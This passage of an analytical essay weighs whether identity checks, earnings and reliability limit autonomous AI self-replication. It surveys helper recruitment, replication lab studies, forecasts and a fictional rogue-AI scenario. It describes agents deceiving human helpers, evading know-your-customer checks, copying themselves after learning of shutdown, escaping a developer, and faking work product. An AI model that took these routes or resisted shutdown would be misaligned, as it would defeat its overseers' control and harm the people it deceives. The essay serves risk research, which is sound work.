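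An agent needs even more people to grow. In the earlier example, a group of copies with 65 owners needed about 27 new owners a month just to avoid shrinking. By comparison, all of RentAHuman's requesters together filled 42 one-person jobs in roughly its first two weeks, most of them probably errands.

### Help from people who don't know whom they serve

An agent that deceives its helpers remains unsponsored, but their documents can get it through an identity check just as a paid sponsor's would.

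A small lie can be enough to get help with a small job. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 claimed poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA. An agent on RentAHuman might not have needed to lie at all. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 that came through software channels, so workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them.

Keeping up a deception for months is harder. A helper whose name is on an account may receive bills, tax letters or questions from the provider, and may ask to meet their employer. Any of these could expose the agent, though a helper who gets paid on time may not investigate much.

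Krook examines what the law would do if an AI agent split a crime into harmless-looking jobs and gave them to different people. In English law, somebody who carries out part of a crime without knowing it is an "innocent agent", and the person who used them is responsible. In an old case Krook cites, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder and did not convict his wife. If an AI agent had planned the same crime, there might be nobody to convict, because the law doesn't treat software as a person capable of intent.

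The paper covers five scenarios: an agent that turns to crime while pursuing a lawful goal, a user who orders a crime, an unknown user, a group of users, and a team of agents. In each, Krook asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired person would be liable, which gives 20 combinations. Only the user who orders a crime is clearly liable. In ten combinations, liability depends on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine, Krook finds no liability.

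That count overstates the gap. Five of the nine combinations concern the agent itself, which current law cannot convict in any scenario. A crime goes unpunished only if nobody else is liable either, and in every scenario the hired person's liability depends on what they knew.

The scenario with an unknown user is the closest to an escaped agent. The hired person may be the only human the police can identify, and Krook expects the police would have a strong incentive to hold that person responsible. A helper who suspected a crime and avoided asking might already be guilty through wilful ignorance. Krook also proposes strict liability, meaning liability regardless of intent, for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge. This would probably deter some paid helpers and make others ask more questions, but it could also punish people whom an agent had fooled.

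Company law could make a helper accountable for longer. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), imagines an agent that remotely hires a nominee to set up a company in person. He proposes that every company have at least one human who has proved their identity and can be held liable, and that this be checked again whenever the company changes hands. A nominee would then find it much harder to take a fee for setting up a company and escape responsibility for it afterward.

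### Could sellers refuse the money?

An earlier debate was about whether sellers of computing power could simply refuse to do business with rogue agents. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that once an open model could earn enough to support itself and adapt to avoid shutdown, it would probably be too late to stop it.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, was less worried. In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, he asked whether such agents would get their money from crime and then buy computing power legitimately. He thought the crimes would be hard to stop but that paying for computing power was "relatively easy to stop". He added that the more work the agents did, the easier they would be to detect and shut down.

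Hjalmar Wijk of METR disagreed. In *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, he pointed out that large numbers of untracked GPUs, the chips that run AI models, were spread around the world, and that many sellers asked for very little identification. He thought that if agents could also recruit people to buy hardware and front companies, keeping them from getting any GPUs would take an extraordinary effort.

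Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also doubted that legitimate purchases would be easy to block. He thought blocking them would require controlling sales and rentals of single machines with eight H100 chips, and estimated that 8 to 12 such machines might be enough to run a model with five terabytes of weights. Another participant reported renting three such machines the week before without a KYC check.

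Ngo and Wijk were partly answering different questions. Wijk agreed that the world could limit the scale of rogue agents and keep them away from most GPUs, but denied that anyone could easily cut them off completely. Both could be right if rogue operations are hard to find until they grow large.

Wijk assumed that a rogue agent could recruit people willing to act for it. An agent with money needs such helpers only where sellers do more than minimal checks on their customers, so stricter checks would make Wijk's argument depend more on this assumption. A helper's name might also make a seller less likely to investigate, since a cloud company has a strong reason to investigate a customer who doesn't pay but much less reason to investigate a verified one who does.

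### Evidence of recruitment at scale

Convincing evidence would involve an agent that nobody had agreed to support at the start, but that then received accounts, money or hosting for months from people unconnected to its developers. New helpers would have to join at least as fast as old ones left. Payment or platform records would need to confirm this, because the agent's own posts could be false and hide an owner.

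Researchers could study recruitment without releasing an agent. They could ask volunteers to lend a dummy account to an AI client, tell only some of them that the client was an AI, and measure how many in each group agreed and how many were still taking part three months later. The difference between the groups would show how much recruitment depends on deception.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public case of an agent without an owner recruiting a human helper. The spiral personas had unpaid helpers, but OpenAI supplied the computing power. RentAHuman's listings attracted a median of 29 applications each in February, so people who want to work are easy to find, but applying for a job takes much less commitment than supporting an agent for months. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers need to repeat the RentAHuman findings on other platforms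 and over time before generalising about how common such use is. Qu and colleagues raise the possibility that self-sovereign agents could one day employ people at scale. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that recruitment would fail, because so few unsponsored agents have existed to attempt it.

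## Whether identity, money or skill limits replication

An agent that finds a human helper, or a seller who asks for no name, can still run out of money or break down. To replicate without human help, an agent has to get past sellers' identity checks, earn more than it costs to run, and work reliably for weeks. Because it needs all three at once, identity checks delay it only if they are the last obstacle it overcomes. Suppose agents become reliable enough in 2027 and profitable enough in 2029. Identity checks would cause no delay if agents could pass them by 2028, but would cause a two-year delay if agents couldn't pass them until 2031.

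The obstacles also affect one another. An agent that can't open an account on a freelancing site will earn less, and an agent with more money can rent a better model, which should make fewer mistakes.

### The break-even condition

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent is self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its operating cost over the same period:

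expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

- Revenue is everything the agent takes in.
- Inference is the cost of running the language model, whether the agent pays for each call or rents the chips.
- Tools are outside software and services, which can include other companies' models.
- Cloud is the rent for servers and storage.
- Transactions are the fees on cryptocurrency payments.
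- Retries are the money wasted on work that fails and has to be done again.

Two figures that Qu and colleagues cite give a rough example of an agent's weekly budget. At about $1 an hour, the rate for MiniMax M2.5 given earlier, running the model nonstop for a week costs about $168. A LinkedIn user named Benavides reported that an agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in one week. That would leave about $32 for tools, servers, fees and failures. Repeating a tenth of the work would cost about $17.

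The figures come from different systems, and people are more likely to post about a good week than a bad one. The agent also earned no more than ten cents a post, so a small cut in what the platform paid would have wiped out the surplus.

An agent can satisfy the condition on average and still go broke. Suppose it has an equal chance each week of earning $400 or nothing, for an average of $200. If it starts with enough money for two weeks, it has a one in four chance of earning nothing in either week and having to stop.

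Qu and colleagues concede that agents can't yet support themselves reliably, but add that an agent doesn't need to be profitable all the time or at every kind of work. This is a fair point about agents that pay by the hour, since one that runs for only 40 hours a week would pay $40 a week at MiniMax's rate and could wait cheaply for profitable work.

### If the agent runs its own model

A price of $1 an hour is possible partly because a model company's chips serve many customers at once. An agent that runs its own copy of the weights has to rent whole chips and pay for them even when they are idle.

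The table applies this to the example. Rents differ between sellers and change often, so the table uses $2 an hour per chip as an illustration. It also gives the rent at which $200 a week would cover only the chips. For the two Qwen models, which are open, it lists the hardware researchers used in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The last row is the 500-billion-parameter model described earlier, which is closer in size to the leading open models.

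| Model | Chips | Weekly rent at $2 an hour per chip | Hourly rent per chip that $200 a week would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $336 | $1.19 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | $672 | $0.60 |
| 500 billion parameters | 13 H100s | $4,368 | $0.09 |

Storing the largest model's parameters in one byte each instead of two would roughly halve the number of chips, but an agent earning $200 a week could still pay only about 17 cents per chip per hour. Several copies of the agent could also share one set of chips. At $2 per chip per hour, 22 copies earning $200 a week each could just about pay to run the largest model with two-byte parameters, but they would all stop if that server stopped.

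Hardware seems to be much better value when it is kept busy. The analyst firm Signal65 calculates that $100 buys 191 correctly completed office tasks from the open model GLM-5.2 on a leased server, or about 52 cents a task. An agent that sold such tasks for a dollar each would make a healthy profit if it had enough customers to keep the server busy.

So for a small agent, renting a model through an account is much cheaper than being independent of model companies.

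### What the Remote Labor Index measures

Freelance work pays much better than ten cents a post. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of it AI agents can do, using 240 projects in fields such as architecture, 3D design, video and data analysis. Most are samples of past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633.

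An agent receives the brief and files and redoes the professional's work. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result and whether it is at least as good as the original. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent's pass rate rose from 2.5% of projects in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the 41.3% for its successor.

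This is the strongest evidence that agents will soon be able to earn a living, but the index does not measure profit. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "dollars earned", which is what the professionals charged for the projects the agent passed. They do not subtract the agent's costs, and nobody paid the agent.

For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety limited how much each model could spend on a project. Dividing that limit by the automation rate gives the highest possible average cost per accepted project, including failed attempts.

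| Model | Automation rate | Spending limit per project | Highest possible cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | About $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | About $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | About $950 |

The real costs were lower, because most attempts did not reach the limit. Still, an agent that spent the full amount would at best have roughly broken even at the average price of $633, and GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 would have lost money. With the same $150 limit and a 41.3% acceptance rate, Fable 5.2 would spend at most $363 per accepted project, which is below that price. The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on projects that take humans longer, so their successes are probably not limited to small, cheap jobs.

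But the best model is expensive to run continuously. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a general set of tests. That is about $35 an hour, or $5,900 for a week without a break. At the index's average project price and a 41.3% success rate, an agent would have to attempt about 23 projects a week to cover that.

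The agent would also have to find 23 clients. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had verified accounts and an average of 89 previous jobs each. A new agent has neither, so on such platforms the identity check also limits what it can earn. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, but a working freelancer can't avoid talking to clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could do a whole job from start to finish.

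Agents also can't reliably tell which of their work is good enough to send. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI system evaluate GPT-5.5's projects, the system accepted 17.9% of them, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it. Freelancers who send clients work like that soon have to pay refunds and get bad ratings.

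Competition may be a bigger obstacle to replication than identity checks or a lack of money or skill. Anyone can rent Fable 5.2, so once it can do a job well, clients can use it themselves or hire one of the many people who do. Prices for that work should fall towards the cost of running the model. A rogue agent would compete with people who have the same model, a bank account and a good reputation, and each copy it made of itself would be another competitor.

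### Businesses run by agents

Andon Labs, a company that builds AI-run businesses, came close to directly testing whether agents can make money when identity is no obstacle. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business received $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email. No human was allowed to help. The businesses launched on 30 November 2026, and after 77 hours all 15 had lost money.

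One business, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177. Another, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89, because they spent little on advertising.

Three days is too short to judge a business. Andon Labs also banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, rules that a rogue agent might ignore. But an agent without a sponsor wouldn't have $1,000 to cover its losses. Even $1,000 would last about five weeks at Astra's rate of loss, and less than one week at the funeral business's rate.

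Shops that agents have run for longer have mostly done badly too. An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. An agent without a physical shop wouldn't have to pay for coffee or premises, but it would still have to pay to run its model. An AI-run shop in San Francisco was also losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

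The best counterexample is a small shop in Anthropic's office, run by an agent named Claudius. It lost money at first. Anthropic then gave Claudius better tools, including a way to collect payment before ordering goods, and a second agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and the shop became profitable, although The Decoder wrote that the way it became profitable exposed deep flaws in the agents' autonomy. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports that the business was doing well after six months.

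An agent can run a small business at a profit. But Anthropic redesigned the system after it failed, humans helped to run it, and the customers were the company's own staff. Less friendly customers are a risk. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded a similar machine to give away all its stock, and it went bankrupt.

Agents may do better at planning. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year with 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water systems were about to get funding. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the plan plausible, and the model estimated a 20–40% chance that it would succeed. If success meant earning $20,000 a year and failure meant earning nothing, the expected income would be about $77 to $154 a week.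 Even the higher figure is below the $168 in the first example, and far below what Fable 5.2 costs to run all week. Mollick stopped before the business launched, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them good value. He suspected it could work with a few hours of human help a week.

Agents sometimes do narrow technical work for less money than humans. METR measured this on a community project to speed up the training of a small language model, where humans had achieved gains of about 1% at an estimated $2,500 each. It uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the amount of spending above which an agent costs more than a human. According to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found improvements of 1–1.5%, with expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars, while two older models made no real progress. An agent that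 could sell work like this might support itself, as Qu and colleagues suggest, without being good at anything else.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents needed energy to keep running. Without being told to, they produced goods, exchanged resources and temporarily helped one another. This shows that agents may try to earn the resources they need, but these agents traded with each other, and the simulation had no customers who could choose to spend their money elsewhere.

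All of this evidence comes from mostly honest businesses. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its revenue may find that fraud or spam pays better, so trials of legal businesses could understate what a rogue agent would earn. Luck matters too, because a windfall the size of Truth Terminal's $1 million would cover $168 a week for more than a century. Most agents could therefore fail to break even while one or two became rich enough to need no further income.

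### Working reliably for weeks

An agent that trades for months has to remember what it decided in the first week. Luna, the agent that manages the San Francisco shop, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

Qu and colleagues consider this kind of failure a central technical problem. An agent works from its own earlier output, so a small error in its notes can affect everything it does afterwards. An agent that rewrites its instructions to fix one fault can introduce another.

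Small risks add up over time. If an agent has a 2% chance each day of making a mistake it can't recover from, such as losing the key to its wallet, it has a 57% chance of lasting four weeks but only about a 2.5% chance of lasting six months. Copies protect it against bad luck, because one can carry on when another fails. They protect it much less against a fault they all share, such as a bad instruction in the files they were copied from.

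Models also fall short on ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An agent doesn't need to match a researcher to survive, but it does need to notice its own mistakes, because it has no colleague to check its work.

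### Copying itself in the laboratory

The technical side of copying is becoming much less of an obstacle. In May 2026, Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in which researchers told agents to break into a second machine, install a language model there and get it running. The researchers built the network and put a single, fairly easy security flaw in each target. The machines already had suitable chips, and the test did not require the agents to open an account or pay for anything.

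The open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy of itself in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, or 19%. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33%, a third open model in 13%, and a fourth in none. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. It is a closed model and had no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen's instead. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in 6%.

Breaking in was often easier than copying the model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but in more than half of those runs, the second agent it launched to do the copying failed to find the model's files.

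In a longer test, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine and did not intervene again. The model copied itself to the second machine, and each new copy copied itself to the next machine until all four were running the model. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

These results show that agents can copy themselves when suitable hardware is within reach and badly protected. They are weaker evidence that a group of copies could survive. To survive, the group has to make new copies faster than people shut down the old ones. At a success rate of 19%, each copy would need more than five attempts on average to replace itself, compared with between one and two at 81%. Real targets would be harder to break into, and few have the right chips. None of the copies had to run for weeks, serve a customer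 or pay to rent hardware.

### Which limit holds back which agent

Identity checks don't limit an agent whose owner keeps paying, unless a provider closes the owner's accounts. The agent can also keep running without a profit, though copies quickly raise the owner's costs. If each copy costs $168 a week and earns $50, the owner loses about $6,100 a year on one copy and more than $600,000 on a hundred. The owner can also restart an agent that breaks, which keeps it running but doesn't make it more reliable. Such an agent could copy itself now, but it would still depend on continuing human help.

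In a launch-and-detach case, the agent starts with accounts and some money, and has to become profitable before the money runs out. The businesses that Andon Labs set up were in almost exactly this position, and after three days none was on course to become profitable in time. Money is probably the tightest limit on these agents at present, followed by reliability. Stricter identity checks would add little delay unless they caused the agent to lose the accounts it started with.

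An ordinary unsponsored agent is limited by identity, money and skill at once. It can't open a bank account, it probably can't earn its running costs, and it may break down within weeks. Removing identity checks today would leave the other two problems. But if agents' earnings improve as quickly as scores on the Remote Labor Index have, identity could become the last obstacle within a year or two, and checks that make almost no difference now would start to cause real delay.

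An escaped frontier model might reach that point first, because it would be better than other agents at earning money and correcting its mistakes. It would also need the most expensive hardware, but it wouldn't need an income or an identity as long as it could keep using stolen machines.

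## How forecasts of autonomous replication treat human sponsors

How much identity checks affect a forecast of autonomous replication depends on whether the forecast counts agents with human sponsors. Forecasters and researchers use words like "autonomous" for very different amounts of human help. If a sponsored agent is enough to make the forecast come true, checks that stop only unsponsored agents will barely change its likelihood, since some people are willing to sponsor one. The same checks could be decisive if the forecast requires an unsponsored agent.

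### Three definitions

Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts, has a question titled *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, which covers the period before 2030. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, which copies the question to a prediction market, gives the full criteria. An AI system built on a language model or something similar must copy itself onto at least 50 devices, and at least one copy must run and make a further copy. At least ten of the devices must belong to someone other than the owner of the rest.

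A system can count as replicating autonomously even if a person releases it deliberately and it sends data back to that person. It doesn't count if it needs an intentional signal from a human operator to keep replicating after its release. These criteria cover who controls the spread, but not who pays for it.

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University, uses a definition that allows much more human help. The researchers told agents built on two open models to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and left them alone. An agent succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The agent built on Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine trials out of ten, and the one built on Llama-3.1-70B in five. In some of its failures, the Llama agent didn't account for the copy needing a language model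 of its own. Another attempt failed when the agent shut down the program running its own model, which it treated as a possible obstacle to the copy.

The researchers sponsored this replication generously, supplying the model files beforehand and a computer with eight A100 chips, enough to run the original and the copy side by side. The paper describes it as replication with no human assistance, which is true only of what happened after they typed the instruction.

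In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. The study's definition of self-replication requires a running copy on a target device "which it has access to". The agent had to log in to the device and install missing software, but the device was a simulated machine on the researchers' own server, so no seller was involved. In one variation, an agent working on an unrelated task discovered that humans meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to, again on hardware the researchers supplied.

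The third definition comes from *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario posted on LessWrong in 2025. It calls an AI rogue if it replicates itself and operates without human oversight. Most of the rogue AIs in the scenario started with money from a human, and many still follow that person's instructions. The scenario counts them as rogue anyway, on the grounds that nobody controls them. This is debatable, because an owner who can close the account an agent runs on has some control over the agent, even if she never uses that control.

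### An owner who pays once and leaves

Suppose an owner opens a cloud account in her own name, puts $1,000 in it, starts an agent that uses an open-weights model, tells it to spread, and never checks on it again. The agent rents servers and starts copies of itself on them. Qu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent might keep operating after its original operator disappears. The table shows whether this agent would count as replicating autonomously.

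| Definition | Does the agent count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan studies | Yes, from the first working copy | The owner's account gives it access to the second server |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Yes, once it copies itself unsupervised | Nobody oversees it, and a human launch makes no difference |
| Metaculus's 50-device question | Possibly | A human release is allowed, but the number and ownership of the devices matter |
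| Only unsponsored agents | No | It runs on an account and money that a human knowingly supplied |

Under the Metaculus criteria, the money would probably be enough, because the copies don't have to survive for any minimum time. At the earlier figure of $1 an hour for model use, 50 copies would cost $50 an hour, so $1,000 would run them for 20 hours, ignoring server rent. The ownership rule is a bigger obstacle, because the agent fails the test if one cloud company owns all 50 machines. It would need at least ten machines that belong to somebody else. Account limits could also stop it, since the owner in the earlier example had room for only 20 copies.

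The criteria don't specify whether a payment counts as an intentional signal to continue, so whoever judged the question would have to decide if the owner came back in the third week and added $500. A strict judge could disqualify an agent because its owner renewed a subscription, while a lenient one could accept an agent that depends on a monthly transfer.

Another question on the same prediction market, Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent*, would exclude this agent for a different reason. It counts both a virus designed by a malicious person and an AI that spreads by itself to gain computing power or avoid being turned off, but only if the spread goes against the wishes of whoever uses the new hardware. The owner in the example is the customer for every server, and she wanted the copies there.

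The agent might later earn its own income and move to hosts unconnected to its owner. A forecaster interested only in unsponsored agents would count it from that point, perhaps months after it met the Fudan definition.

### How much identity checks change a probability

Suppose, for illustration, that by some date there is a 60% chance that a sponsored agent has replicated and a 20% chance that an unsponsored one has. If the two events are independent, the chance that neither has happened is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, so the chance that at least one has happened is 68%.

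If removing identity checks doubled the second figure to 40%, the chance of at least one agent would rise to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76%. A forecaster who counts every agent would see the probability rise by eight percentage points, while one who counts only unsponsored agents would see it double.

The change in the combined probability is the change in the unsponsored probability multiplied by the chance that no sponsored agent succeeds. Here that is 20 points × 0.4, or 8 points. The same doubling would add only 2 points if sponsored replication were 90% likely, and 18 points if it were 10% likely.

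The same method works on a published figure, the 82% at which Manifold's copy of the 50-device question stood in April 2025. If unsponsored agents have a 20% chance of succeeding, and sponsored agents' success is independent of theirs, sponsored agents must have a 77.5% chance. Doubling the unsponsored chance to 40% would raise the total from 82% to 86.5%, a change that would be hard to tell from ordinary movement in a small market.

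The two outcomes are probably not independent, though, because both kinds of agent rely on similar models, so a better model will help both. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that models become good enough by the date. If they do, the chance of replication is 90% for sponsored agents and 30% for unsponsored ones, and if they don't, neither kind succeeds. The overall figures are still 60% and 20%, but the chance of at least one success is now 62%. Removing the checks would double the 30% chance for unsponsored agents to 60%, but would raise the chance of at least one success only to 64%. The checks therefore matter even less to a forecast that counts both kinds of agent when both depend on better models.

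A sponsored outbreak might instead frighten hosts and governments into precautions that prevent a later escape. In the extreme case where the two never happen together, the chance of at least one is 60% + 20% = 80%, and removing the checks would raise it to 100%.

An agent can also fit both descriptions at different times, as the one with the $1,000 would if it outgrew its owner's account. Checks that stopped such an agent while it was still sponsored would also prevent an unsponsored one. And if checks slow down agents with owners, removing the checks would raise the 60% as well. If it rose to 70% and the other figure doubled, the total would be 82%, assuming the events were independent.

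### When the unsponsored case dominates

A forecaster who cares more about harm than about whether replication happens at all can multiply the probability of each kind of success by the average harm it would do. If a sponsored success does one unit of harm on average and an unsponsored success does *h* units, expected harm under the original probabilities is 0.6 + 0.2*h*. Unsponsored agents account for more than half of it when *h* is greater than 3.

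| Harm of an unsponsored success, relative to a sponsored one | Expected harm with checks | Expected harm without checks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 77% |
| 100 | 20.6 | 40.6 | 97% |

If an unsponsored success is ten times as harmful as a sponsored one, removing the checks raises expected harm by 77%, even though the chance of at least one success rises only from 68% to 76%. The 77% figure doesn't require the two events to be independent, because expected harms add up either way. It does assume that neither outbreak changes the harm from the other.

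The threshold of 3 depends on counting each kind of success at most once. If willing owners are common, there could be many sponsored outbreaks before the first escape. A forecaster who expects 30 sponsored outbreaks and 0.25 unsponsored ones by the date should compare those numbers instead. Unsponsored outbreaks would then account for more of the expected harm only if each were more than 120 times as harmful as a sponsored one.

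The reasons given earlier support a high value of *h* but not a specific one. Someone who thinks the first escape could be catastrophic might reasonably choose a value in the thousands, which would make the checks on unsponsored agents matter more than almost anything about sponsored ones.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The scenario is a variation on *AI 2027*, an account of very rapid AI progress in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly capable models. In early 2026 in the variation, a developer produces the first AI that can replicate over the cloud without human control. The first wave of rogue AIs begins about six months later, when somebody openly releases a sufficiently capable model.

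In one forecast, people release the model, so it doesn't have to escape. Some deploy it with poor safeguards, while others deliberately send it out with a mission and usually some cryptocurrency to get started. Most of the early agents have instructions to earn money, and they spend most of what they earn on more computing power. Many turn to crime. Governments set up teams to hunt the agents, but can't remove them all without closing most of the world's data centres.

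By November 2026 about 100,000 instances are running, with these goals:

| Goal | Share | Who launched them |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | Mostly people and companies, to whom most of the agents send deposits; others earn only to make more copies |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | States |
| Miscellaneous, from helping people to spreading a message | 7% | Various people, some of whom said only to do whatever the agent wanted |
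| Destruction | 3% | Curious or malicious people; some agents also acquire these goals later |

More than half of the agents in the first group, or more than 35% of all agents, send money to whoever launched them. With the state-backed agents included, at least 55% of the total had a sponsor at launch. A forecaster who counted only unsponsored agents would count at most 45,000 of the 100,000, and probably far fewer.

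The smallest group, the 3% of agents that are destructive, shows why harm and sponsorship don't always coincide. These agents cause most of the harm if they do, on average, more than about 32 times as much damage as the others. But many of them had human launchers who told them what to do, including some who just wanted to see what would happen.

Strict identity checks begin only in 2027, after the wave. In February, China steals a much stronger model, Agent-2, and the US government begins using it for autonomous cyberattacks. Some Agent-2 instances used in these attacks rent servers, and one cloud provider notices several accounts making large purchases with cryptocurrency. The provider, or one of its employees, copies the weights and sells access to them, because reporting the discovery would probably lead to confiscation without compensation. Agent-2 soon replaces most of the older rogue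 AIs.

Many countries then make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, and cloud companies have to run very thorough know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The companies object because they profit from these customers. The checks make computing power harder to get, but many agents get around them by hacking, using false or stolen identities, or finding humans to help. By around April 2027 there are about a million instances, ten times as many as in November, which implies a doubling roughly every six weeks.

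The checks come after the first wave, so they could not have delayed it. The scenario includes no estimate of how many agents there would have been without the checks, so the growth to a million doesn't show that the checks failed. Even if they had halved the growth rate, the population might still have risen quickly.

In the scenario, several hundred thousand rogue AIs and a few million people also join a movement for AI rights. One reader commented that the scenario still underestimated how hard such agents would work to win human followers. Someone argued in reply that Agent-2 is too large for the rogue population to exceed a few million instances, which would limit the effect.

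The most dangerous escape in this scenario has no human sponsor. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, a companion post by the same author, describes the AIs of mid-2026 as too weak to be a major threat. In October 2027, a far stronger OpenBrain model, Agent-4, escapes after learning that the company plans to shut it down in favour of a safer version. A forecast of the first rogue AI, which involves people with open models, would therefore not cover the most dangerous one, a company's own model that escapes more than a year later.

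### What had happened by December 2026

The scenario was roughly right about when open models would become capable enough to replicate, if simplified tests are a good guide. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that GLM-5.2 (an open model available by July) and stronger models could complete the whole replication process in Anthropic's tests. Reuters (2026), in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, reports that the tests left out some security steps.

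There is no public evidence of a wave of anything like 100,000 self-replicating agents, or of the government task forces and public alarm that accompany it in the scenario. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguished AIs that break into other systems or out of their test environments, which had both happened, from AIs that escape completely, which remained hypothetical.

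In late November, *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorted the year's headlines into four kinds of event: the OpenAI agents that broke out and attacked Hugging Face, badly configured tests at Anthropic, a security problem involving the coding tool Cursor, and a controlled study with decoy systems. None of these is a population of agents that supports itself financially and spreads.

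The Automaton project came closest to the scenario's first wave, because its owners gave agents money and told them to earn more. But even if all of the roughly 18,000 registered agents had kept running, they would have been less than a fifth of the scenario's November figure.

A smaller number of agents could exist without anyone knowing. In September Anthropic described four incidents in which its models acted improperly during cybersecurity tests. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January and was discovered only in August. If a company can overlook an incident in its own records for seven months, outsiders could easily overlook a few quiet agents on rented servers, though they are much less likely to overlook 100,000 agents, many of them committing crimes.

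Strict identity checks can't explain why the wave failed to appear, because the United States had not introduced the rules that the scenario places in 2027. Ordinary bank and card checks existed, but an owner can pass those. It is more likely that few people tried seriously and that agents couldn't earn enough. Running 100,000 agents at $24 a day each would cost $2.4 million a day, and most of the businesses that agents ran in late 2026 lost money. This is some evidence that sponsored replication is harder than in the scenario, though the scenario's overall picture would still hold if the wave came a year late.

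### Other dated forecasts

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects median predictions from Metaculus and Manifold. Several are about replication or escape, and they differ in the kind of agent they cover.

| Event | By | Probability | Kind of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model copies its weights out and runs elsewhere | March 2027 | 16% | Mainly unsponsored, though an insider could help |
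| Small models replicate on smart devices | June 2027 | 47% | Probably either kind |
| AI models replicate and survive in the wild | December 2029 | 67% | Unclear from the label |
| An AI system spreads across the internet like a virus | January 2030 | 82% | Either kind, including a deliberate release |
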